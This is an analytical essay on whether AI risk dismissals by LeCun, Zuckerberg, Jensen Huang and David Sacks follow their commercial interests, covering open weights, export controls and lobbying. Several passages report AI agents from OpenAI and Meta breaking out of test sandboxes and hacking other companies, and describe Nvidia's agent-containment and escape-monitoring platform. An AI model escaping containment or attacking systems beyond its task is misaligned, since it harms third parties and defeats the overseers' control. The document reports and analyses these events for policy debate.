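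The proposal is also not a defence of the models that companies use today. While still at Meta, LeCun said that AI should be safe "by design not by fine-tuning", and that language models relied on fine-tuning alone (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). In 2026 he called them intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal. In Seoul, however, he offered the reassurance that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo this by fine-tuning it again.

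In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, without a person directing the attack. Interviewed for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He is probably right that better containment would have prevented the attack. But if his account is correct, the incident supports Russell's point, because agents with no urge to dominate anyone still attacked another company while doing their job.

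### Will engineers make AI safe as they made aircraft safe?

LeCun's third argument is that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he said a properly engineered system was extremely unlikely to cause major harm. In Seoul, he claimed that developing AI would be safer than building a jet, given appropriate safety standards. He added that AI improves step by step in many separate fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over.

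Jet engines did become remarkably reliable through decades of gradual work, but regulators and crash investigators contributed as well as engineers. Authorities certify new aircraft before passengers may board them, and investigators publish the causes of crashes. In 2019 regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Nobody could ground an open-weight model, so the comparison supports compulsory testing before release, which Meta opposed when it lobbied against SB 1047. No authority would certify an airliner that crashed on one flight in a hundred, and Bengio likewise considers even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable, according to Fortune.

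Zuckerberg does not share LeCun's confidence that progress must be gradual. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he writes that an AI system that improves itself could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so become more powerful than all other systems combined. That is speculation, but LeCun's observation that progress has been gradual so far does not rule it out. Even gradual progress can surprise experts. The evening before Aaronson, a computer scientist, heard about the Riemann proof, someone at a dinner asked him whether AI would need several more years to find one.

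### Did the views come before the money?

LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013 to set up its AI laboratory, and his well-known dismissals of AI takeover all came later. The timing test therefore cannot show that his views predate his commercial stake. The timing is at most weak evidence against him, though, because few people asked computer scientists about AI takeover before Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014.

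LeCun and Zuckerberg held their views long before Meta had open models to defend. The New York Times later reported that in November 2014 Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner with LeCun and other Facebook staff, who tried to persuade Musk that his fears of AI were mistaken. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in early 2016 about fears that machines would take over, he called them "more hysterical". Facebook was already using AI to select posts and advertisements, so he had a general stake in the technology. But Llama was still seven years away, so it cannot have been the reason for his opinion.

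People without such a stake also hold the dismissive view. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who works full-time at Inria, a French public research institute, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). His example shows that an expert can reach this view without working for Meta, though not how common it is among independent researchers.

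### LeCun after Meta

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, so his views before and after can be compared. His opinion of extinction risk did not change. In June 2023, while at Meta, he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In October 2026, he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents.

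The test is weaker than it looks because LeCun acquired a new stake almost immediately. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models. Smith (2025) reported that it was seeking a valuation of about $3.5bn, and according to Capacity it later raised $1.03bn in its first funding round. LeCun now has a financial stake in his claim that language models are a dead end. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that hundreds of billions of dollars rested on the hope that language models would reach human-level intelligence, and called that hope "complete BS".

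However, LeCun had made the technical case for world models in a long paper in 2022, and he kept making it while Meta spent heavily on language models. On this question, he held his opinion before he had his new stake, and he was arguing against his employer's products. He also says that he had no technical influence on Llama.

His new company, AMI Labs, even gives him a reason to exaggerate the danger, since he could present rival language models as a threat to humanity and his own design as the safe alternative. He calls those models unsafe but has not called them a threat to humanity. This suggests he is sincere, but the evidence is modest because public fear of AI could also hurt his company, and because he would find it embarrassing to change his mind after ridiculing the idea for a decade.

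LeCun is quick to question other people's motives. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he advised readers not to listen to the chief executives of AI laboratories because of their vested interests. He told Forlini that people in AI safety usually "have an agenda to push" and that some suffered from "paranoia". As an executive chairman, LeCun has a vested interest too. He was also careless at least once, when he signed the Andreessen Horowitz letter that declared the black-box problem resolved. His arguments deserve attention because others can check them, and those checks have revealed weak points.

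### What Meta opened and what it kept

Zuckerberg's position on open models has changed more than LeCun's position on extinction. In 2024 he wrote that open models would be safer than the alternatives. A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The reversal was only partial, because he had said in a 2024 podcast that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed qualitatively and release no longer seemed responsible.

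Meta then mixed open releases with proprietary ones, and kept the weights of Muse Spark, its new flagship, to itself. It returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that can run on a laptop. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026), it also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Meta released a newer version in September but would not say whether it would publish its weights too (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

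In October, Meta launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept them closed. It published Muse Spark Open a few days later. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks the open model was probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. He ranks it as the best American open model by some distance, but behind the best Chinese ones. The closed Muse Wonder was close to the best models in the world on standard tests.

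In his August essay, Zuckerberg gave an organisational reason for the timing, writing that Meta would resume some open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". He did not say that the safety concerns of 2025 had been resolved. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company wants everyone to have access to the best models and that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in Meta's safety framework. Nolan suggests that Meta also had a commercial reason, because its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic and openness would set the company apart.

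Meta's business has also changed since 2024. It now offers developers access to its models through its own service, and Zuckerberg plans to charge people who want extra computing power. The licence for Muse Spark Open requires companies to make a separate agreement if they use the model in their products and take in more than $20m a month. Lambert notes that other developers use such clauses to get a share of the revenue when companies resell access. These changes weaken the argument that Meta loses nothing by giving its models away, and Meta now keeps its strongest models closed while giving away a less capable one.

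A cautious company might do the same for safety reasons, so the pattern alone does not prove a commercial motive. But it fits badly with Zuckerberg's argument in the essay that superintelligence is dangerous when few people control it and safe when everyone has it. If he is right, Meta has most reason to publish its strongest model. He could reply that people can use Muse Wonder without having its weights. But if that is enough to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, open weights are less necessary.

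The essay is less dismissive than his "hysterical" remark. Zuckerberg lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control among the risks, although he is surprised that so many AI developers talk of "doom". He also promises Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. That is a real concession, but he controls Meta through his shares, so the directors may find it hard to overrule him. The essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

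LeCun's answer to the problem of control is his weakest argument. He says that people will not adopt personal AI agents they don't trust, so if billions adopt them, developers will have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. But people often trust products whose faults they cannot see. Hundreds of millions smoked cigarettes before scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer.

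### Are open weights safer?

Zuckerberg's case for open weights is worth considering regardless of what Meta earns from them. Outsiders can test an open model and study its internal workings, as Transluce did with Llama. Defenders can run one on their own machines without asking a supplier's permission. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during its security incident.

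LeCun, like Mensch, also worries about concentrated power. He told Fridman that he considered it "a much bigger danger than everything else". Open weights do protect customers from being cut off by a supplier, since no company can withdraw a model that others have already copied.

But the same permanence makes a dangerous release impossible to undo. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional training against misuse and recommends that businesses add further guardrails. An attacker will not add them, and as the debate over SB 1047 showed, removing built-in safeguards can be quick and cheap. According to Meta, Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, so an attacker would not need a cloud company that might notice the misuse.

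Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have the same models and more computing power. In his thought experiment, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure. This could be true in the long run, after AI has found and fixed most of the flaws in the world's software. Until then, an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw to break into a hospital, and many hospitals are slow to install patches.

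The reply is less persuasive for biological weapons. More computing power may help scientists design a vaccine, but they still need time to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate people. Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging this risk, and proposes that society "adjust our strategy" if harmful cases begin to appear. That plan is reasonable for a model on a company's servers, but with an open-weight model the adjustment would come too late, because anyone who wanted a copy could already have one when the first case appeared.

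How much risk a release adds depends on what people can already download. Muse Spark Open is weaker than Chinese models that came out in July and August 2026, so it probably gave attackers little they did not already have. Withholding it would have deprived researchers and small companies of a useful American model for a small gain in safety. This reasoning does not justify being the first to publish a model that can, for instance, guide an amateur through making a pathogen. It also becomes circular if every developer excuses a release by pointing to the one before.

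The sensible policy is therefore to judge each model before release by testing what it can do with its safeguards removed and comparing it with the open models already available. Meta accepts in its framework that a model must meet safety thresholds before release. The remaining dispute is over who sets them, and Meta has a financial interest in setting them itself.

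## Jensen Huang, Nvidia and the "zero percent" claim

Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI companies train and run their models, and its growth depends on those companies buying more of them. Meta could stop publishing models and still support itself through advertising, but Nvidia has no second business on that scale. In September 2026, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no chance that AI would end the world by 2030. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both important customers, had just called for slower development.

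Huang still runs Nvidia. He stepped down on 12 November 2026, but the board unanimously reinstated him as president, chief executive and director on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

### From microwave ovens to zero

In a 2023 New Yorker profile by the journalist Stephen Witt, Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. The comparison is reassuring only if engineers understand AI as well as they understand microwaves, and they do not. Witt, who later wrote Huang's biography, found that Huang saw zero risk in developing superintelligence, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World’s Most Coveted Microchip* (2025). Huang was less definite in another interview before the CBS one. TechSpot reported that he declined to answer directly when asked about Elon Musk's estimate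 of a 20% chance that AI could destroy humanity.

In a July interview with Axios (2026), Huang called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". He wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy.

The argument became much more public in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing a slowdown, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed. Two days later Huang was speaking at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, when President Donald Trump phoned him. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience that talk of an AI takeover was a hoax.

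Huang agreed with the president in general terms but did not repeat the word. Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that Huang also praised Coxon's courage. He thought a company that felt it had lost control should pace itself or stop for a while.

On 18 September, CBS released an excerpt of its interview with Huang, in which he said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He called such warnings irresponsible and said the people giving them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he did not know their motives. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) also quotes him calling concerns about AI safety legitimate.

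### Did his position harden?

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, argued that it had. But Huang made the remark about pacing on 14 September, only four days before the CBS excerpt. An earlier report from the same news site, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), also gives the September date.

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two statements is that Huang was talking about different things. At the summit he was discussing what a company should do if it had lost control, and on CBS whether the world would end by a certain date. He also told CBS that development should go as fast as possible "but not faster than we should", which leaves room for a pause. Neither a new proposal nor new evidence explains the difference. Amodei had published his essay before Huang made the milder statement, and the summer's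 most striking evidence, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, was a reason for more concern.

Huang's view of other people's motives did change. In May he thought that people who warned of an apocalypse were trying to help, although their predictions would backfire, according to Ma (2026). In July he suggested that some companies wanted regulations that would favour them. Shortly before Amodei's essay, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for the security business: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". He made the accusation about ulterior reasons six days after the essay.

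His suspicion therefore predates the slowdown proposal, but he made his harshest remark when the proposal had powerful supporters and had begun to affect Nvidia's share price. That timing is consistent with either a strategic statement or a sincere belief that his customers were frightening people for no reason. He still has to answer his customers' arguments, whatever their motives.

### What a probability of zero would require

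A probability of exactly zero cannot change. By Bayes' rule, if someone starts with a zero probability of disaster, then after any new evidence

P(disaster | evidence) = P(evidence | disaster) × 0 ÷ P(evidence) = 0

Nothing an AI system did could persuade such a person that it was dangerous. Huang presumably meant something looser, that the chance was too small to bother with. He could reach a figure like that by multiplying the steps that a disaster would need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that somebody builds a sufficiently capable system by 2030, a 10% chance that such a system turns against people, and a 1% chance that it then manages to kill everyone:

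0.20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

A 0.02% chance rounds to 0%. The probability is this low partly because the deadline is short and partly because the outcome is so extreme. Even a terrible pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Yet a 0.02% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 1.6 million expected deaths, and no government would ignore that risk from a chemical plant. The probability of a disaster that killed millions could also be far higher, since killing millions would be much easier than killing everyone.

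Such low numbers could be justified by tests showing that the best models cannot carry out some essential step, or that people can reliably contain them. Studies of factories and robots could also support them by showing that AI systems could not sustain themselves without human workers by 2030. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the chance were 10% a year, there would be a 66% chance of getting through four years without one.

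Huang's forecasts rule out the easiest argument for a low risk estimate, which is Yann LeCun's claim that current AI is too limited to be dangerous. Huang expects people to be able to know everything and accomplish anything soon, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of his interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. Another Chinese account, Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火* (2026), reports that he predicts hundreds of billions of AI agents will be at work and that demand for computing may grow a billionfold. To defend a low estimate alongside these forecasts, he needs a strong argument that people will stay in control.

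### Four reasons, and how well they hold up

Huang's main complaint is that the predictions have no scientific basis. When Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton more or less agrees, and has called such estimates a "wild guess". But if nobody can measure the risk, the reasonable conclusion is that it is uncertain, and Huang's zero is also a guess. The two men were also estimating different things, because societal collapse is a broader outcome than the end of the world, and Huang's figure had a deadline.

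Huang also says that people who predict doom have a "horrible" track record. He has a point about jobs, since Hinton once expected AI to make radiologists redundant and hospitals still want more of them. That is a reason to distrust Hinton's timing, but it helps little in judging the risk of extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction of it.

Huang's second reason is that frightening people does harm. He told Klein that young people might not go to college because they feared AI would take their jobs, and told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. Both harms are plausible, and anyone who presents a guess as a finding deserves criticism. But whether the fear does more harm than good depends on how large the risk is, so these harms are not evidence that the risk is small.

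Huang thinks existing law is adequate, and his argument is better than his critics tend to admit. He says the companies that want a slowdown are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" rather than asking for new ones. He told Klein that he had never heard a chief executive ask for exemptions from antitrust and product liability law in order to control his own pace. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may well break antitrust law, so a joint slowdown might need an exemption, and the public should be wary of granting one. An exemption from product liability would be even harder to defend.

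However, Hong notes that Amodei has also proposed having independent evaluators check companies against common safety standards, which would add to the companies' duties. Existing law also acts mainly after harm has occurred, which was the weakness in Dickinson's similar argument. Huang accepts more oversight than his attacks on "doomsday" suggest. He said he was not against regulation (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*) and supported outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

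Huang also asks why anyone who believes these warnings keeps building. He told Klein that a laboratory that cannot control its AI should not release it, and that if laboratories insist control is impossible, "we have to shut the labs down". A company that fears its own product does owe the public an explanation. Companies usually say that if one of them stopped alone, less careful rivals would carry on. That argument is coherent, though companies don't always make it sincerely, and it is why Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

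Withholding a product is also not enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, so a model can do damage before its developer sells it. Closing the laboratory would deal with that, but somebody would have to decide when it had lost control of a model. If that decision relied on the laboratory's own report, the threat of closure would give it a strong reason to keep quiet. Outside auditors would therefore need the power to inspect unreleased work.

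### Verification, and a slowdown by another name

Huang regards safety as an engineering problem. He told Klein that AI is software with objectives and no will of its own, and that developers can keep it safe by isolating and testing it. Nvidia puts 80% of its research and development into verification, which is checking that a design works as intended. He estimated that AI laboratories put about 80% into new capabilities and 20% into safety evaluation, and said the proportions should gradually flip.

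The analogy fails because engineers verify a chip by comparing its design with a specification of what it must do for each input, and nobody has written such a specification for a language model that talks to millions of people. Researchers also cannot yet read a model's reasoning well enough to make up for this. Developers can test models extensively, but passing the tests proves less than it does for a chip.

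His proposal would nonetheless be a serious slowdown. If a laboratory spends $10bn a year and moves from 80% on capabilities to 20%, its capabilities budget falls from $8bn to $2bn. To spend $8bn on capabilities again, it would have to quadruple its total budget to $40bn. Few of the people Huang calls alarmists have asked for so much. But testing models also takes computing power, so Nvidia could sell as many chips as before. A slowdown that reduced the building of data centres would be worse for its sales.

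Huang is more relaxed about AI that helps to develop its successors. At the summit he called this a natural advance that laboratories already use, and cited developers' tests before release as a safeguard, according to iNews24's *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화* (2026), a Korean report. In 2023 he had wanted a stricter safeguard, which such tests do not guarantee. "No AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop," he said then, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Witt's biography.

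### A product against rogue agents

On 28 September, ten days after the CBS excerpt, Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes its two main parts, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell runs AI agents in isolated environments and restricts their access to files, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agents from outside, on separate Nvidia processors, and Nvidia says it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to get out. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if laboratories had been using it in their tests.

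Huang said at the launch that society would realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety". This is consistent with his "zero percent" claim, because an agent that steals a password is a much smaller danger than one that kills everybody. But the two dangers are related, because in both a system gets past the limits that people set for it. A system that was better at finding software flaws would be harder to contain. A sandbox also cannot stop an agent from doing harm with access that its owner has given it.

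The launch came less than three weeks after Huang suggested that the security industry profits from alarm about AI. Nvidia now profits from the same alarm, at least when customers buy its processors to run Sentry. Nvidia's financial interest is no reason to think the product useless, just as a security company's is no reason to dismiss its warnings.

### What Nvidia stands to lose

Nvidia took in $215.9bn in the financial year to January 2026, about three and a half times as much as two years earlier. Data centres accounted for roughly nine-tenths of it. Huang told Klein that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50bn to build. A slowdown that postponed ten of them would delay $500bn of spending, and Nvidia's chips are among the largest costs.

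Nvidia has also promised to buy parts years in advance. When an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast cited a report that these commitments would reach $250bn, Huang replied that the company had made "enormous commitments" to its suppliers. If demand fell, Nvidia would lose sales and still have to pay for parts it no longer needed.

Investors saw the threat at once. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). A fall of that size would take $170bn off a market value of $5tn, which Nvidia first reached in October 2025. Huang owns 3% to 4% of the company, so his share of the loss would be $5bn to $7bn. One day's trading is a crude measure of the threat, and other technology shares fell too.

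The company also invests in its customers. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI, though the following February it agreed to invest $30bn. In November 2025 it promised up to $10bn to Anthropic, and it owns shares in Mistral. Developers can spend this money on computing power, much of which comes from Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia gets back part of its investment as revenue. A slowdown would then reduce both Nvidia's sales and the value of its shares in the developers. These holdings also mean that Huang was questioning the motives of companies that Nvidia partly owns.

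### Export controls and lobbying

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to limit China's military and its progress in AI. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, but in April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5bn, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8bn of sales in the following quarter. Its revenue that quarter was $46.7bn, so the restriction cost it roughly 15% of its potential sales.

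Huang called the controls a failure that encouraged China to develop its own chips. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, but the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government.

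A dismissive view of AI risk also helps Nvidia defend selling chips to China, because the case for withholding them from a rival is stronger if the technology is dangerous. Yet Huang also cites competition with China as a reason for America not to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with selling it chips. He answers that America does better when the world, including China, builds on American technology. This is a serious argument, but Chinese companies can still use the chips to catch up. In July 2026 the White House's top science official said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips to copy Anthropic's technology, Axios reported.

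Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 was mostly about where it could sell its chips. It opposed the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Nvidia also fought the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over customers in China, and Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill. In August the company argued publicly against compulsory kill switches and backdoors in chips, warning that hackers would exploit them. That security problem is real, but controls built into chips are also one of the few ways a government could enforce a limit on AI training.

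In December 2025, Huang said that separate state AI laws would bring the industry to a halt and called for a single federal standard. In 2026 he told policymakers, through Axios, to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that had not happened. He can also speak to the president directly. *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) quotes him as saying in June that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night".

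### How far the view follows the money

The timing test does not help with Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has had a stake in computing ever since. The reversal test helps only a little more. Nvidia's revenue has more than tripled since he compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023, and he is about as unworried now as he was then. That consistency suggests he believes what he says, but the evidence is weak because his stake was already enormous in 2023 and someone who sees zero risk cannot become less worried.

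Critics think Nvidia's business interests shape Huang's view of AI risk. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Huang is "doubtless talking his agenda and book". The LessWrong reviewer guessed that Huang reasons mostly from what is good for Nvidia, and expected him to think hard about alignment once it threatened the company, but could not tell whether he would try to solve the problem or persuade people not to worry about it. In September 2026 Huang did some of both, although the safety platform confines agents and does not give them better aims.

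Huang's policy positions are more revealing than his "zero percent" claim. He supports liability, outside audits and more verification, which would fall mainly on Nvidia's customers, and verification and containment would also increase chip sales. He opposes a slowdown and export controls, both of which would reduce Nvidia's sales. An engineer with no shares in the company might hold the same positions, since a slowdown has real drawbacks and testing is useful. His demand to close laboratories that cannot control their AI is the only position that goes against Nvidia's commercial interest, because it could lose Nvidia some of its largest customers, but he has not named a laboratory that he thinks should close.

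## Investors in US federal AI policy: David Sacks and Leading the Future

David Sacks, a venture investor, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He kept his position at Craft Ventures, the firm he co-founded, while he was an adviser. He was one of Jensen Huang's allies in the White House when Huang wanted permission to sell Nvidia's chips abroad. Other investors tried to shape federal policy through elections. Their largest group was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

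### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks was an early executive at PayPal and in 2012 sold Yammer, a business communications start-up, to Microsoft for $1.2bn. He co-hosts *All-In*, a popular podcast about technology and politics. He joined the administration as an unpaid "special government employee", a temporary status that allows up to 130 days of government work a year alongside an outside job.

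US criminal law bars officials from working on government matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. Sacks received two in March 2025. The first allowed him to work on "particular matters of general applicability" to digital assets, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. He could help write rules for the whole crypto industry but not decide an individual company's case. The second waiver concerned AI.

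Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200m in crypto holdings, of which at least $85m belonged to Sacks himself. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee, he kept private shares in crypto companies worth less than 3.8% of his investment assets. He was also selling his stakes in the companies that build the largest AI models and data centres, such as xAI and Meta, according to a White House memo that Axios (2025) covered that June.

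The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) found that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft, including 449 in companies with ties to AI. The AI waiver listed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and classified the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Forty-one of the companies had "AI" in their names.

The White House, by contrast, said that Sacks had sold or begun to sell over 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict of interest. Both figures can be right, because the White House apparently left out most of the software companies, while the Times counted all stakes equally, whatever their value. Sacks's public filings do not disclose what the stakes are worth.

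The Times defined AI companies broadly, including those that merely advertised AI services, as nearly all software companies did by 2025. But the White House's classification was too narrow for a waiver meant to cover future policy. Officials wrote in the waiver that many of the software companies made no material use of AI in their core business, but that many probably would in the future.

Sacks's spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false. She said he had followed the rules and that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which kinds of AI company he should sell his stakes in. Sacks said on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth", according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). He did give up any later gains on those investments,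 though selling shares at a fair price is not in itself a loss. Fortune (2025) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other Silicon Valley leaders responded to the story, and dozens of Sacks's friends in the industry defended him online.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous analysis and compared them to a pardon in advance. The ethics office's approval is also less reassuring than usual, because Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver.

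The Times's examples are suggestive at most, and it did not show that any particular decision had made Sacks richer. Anduril, a defence company in which he has a stake, won a $159m Army contract two months after the administration published an AI plan he helped write. Anduril said it had worked with the Army before the plan existed. Sacks also stayed on the board of Glue, a start-up with an AI chat product, which announced $20m of new funding in October 2025 from investors including Craft. His spokeswoman said the funding had been completed the year before.

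Sacks's policies suit his remaining investments better than those he sold. Most of the remaining investments are in young software companies, which gain when models are cheap, plentiful and lightly regulated. Meta, Amazon and xAI, which he sold, also gain from light rules, but they could afford to comply with strict ones. The sales therefore reduced the size of his financial interest more than they changed which policies would benefit him.

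### A forecast of many competing models

Sacks did not always deny that AI might threaten humanity. On a 2025 episode of *All-In*, the hosts repeatedly accepted that the risk was real. He usually argued that events were making it less likely.

In an August 2025 post quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks wrote that several companies were competing vigorously. People who feared a rapid takeover had instead expected one system to improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and take control. He also said that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function" and that people had to give them tasks and context, check the output and repeat the process. Fortune (2025) adds that he saw the spread of open-source models as a check on monopoly and expected start-ups to build specialised products on top of general models.

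The first point was a fair reading of the market at the time. Close competition makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it does little to prevent misuse. An attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, and more developers mean more chances to find one. Competition also gives each developer a reason to rush its tests.

The second point has aged badly, since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while pursuing a task that people had given them.

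In January 2026, while still in office, Sacks warned that America might lose the AI race because of "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He was partly concerned about customers. He told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that the technologies with the biggest ecosystems of apps and developers win, and that a country that falls behind struggles to catch up.

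That reasoning also supported exporting chips. In May 2025 Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Analysts thought Nvidia could make as much as $200bn from the sales, according to the Times. Some White House officials feared that China would get access to the chips. In July Sacks and Huang urged Trump to allow chip sales to China, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended. Sacks's spokeswoman said none of his holdings had benefited from the Emirates deal. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, replies in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that he had held shares in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

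### The charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

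Weeks later, Sacks discussed the same theme with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz on their firm's podcast. a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) advertises the episode as exposing the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. Sacks also attacked what he called a "doomer industrial complex", meaning wealthy donors who pay for work on AI safety. Fortune (2025) put the charge to the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who answered that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people take it seriously. He is right, and by the same reasoning, investors who deny the risk are not wrong just because they have a financial stake in AI.

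One partial test of the capture charge is whether the laws Anthropic supported would burden small companies more than Anthropic itself. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply in August 2026 that his company tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and spare smaller ones, usually by exempting companies below a certain revenue or spending on training. California's SB 53 fits this description, since it applies only to the largest developers. A more plausible version of the charge is that such rules could grow later, or hinder a rival just as it becomes a serious competitor. This test does not address whether the warnings also help Anthropic's business.

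Sacks also objected on practical grounds, comparing an AI regulator to a DMV, the type of state office that licenses American drivers and is notorious for its queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China imposed no such delay. Kahn replied that most people support licensing drivers and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He also pointed out that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

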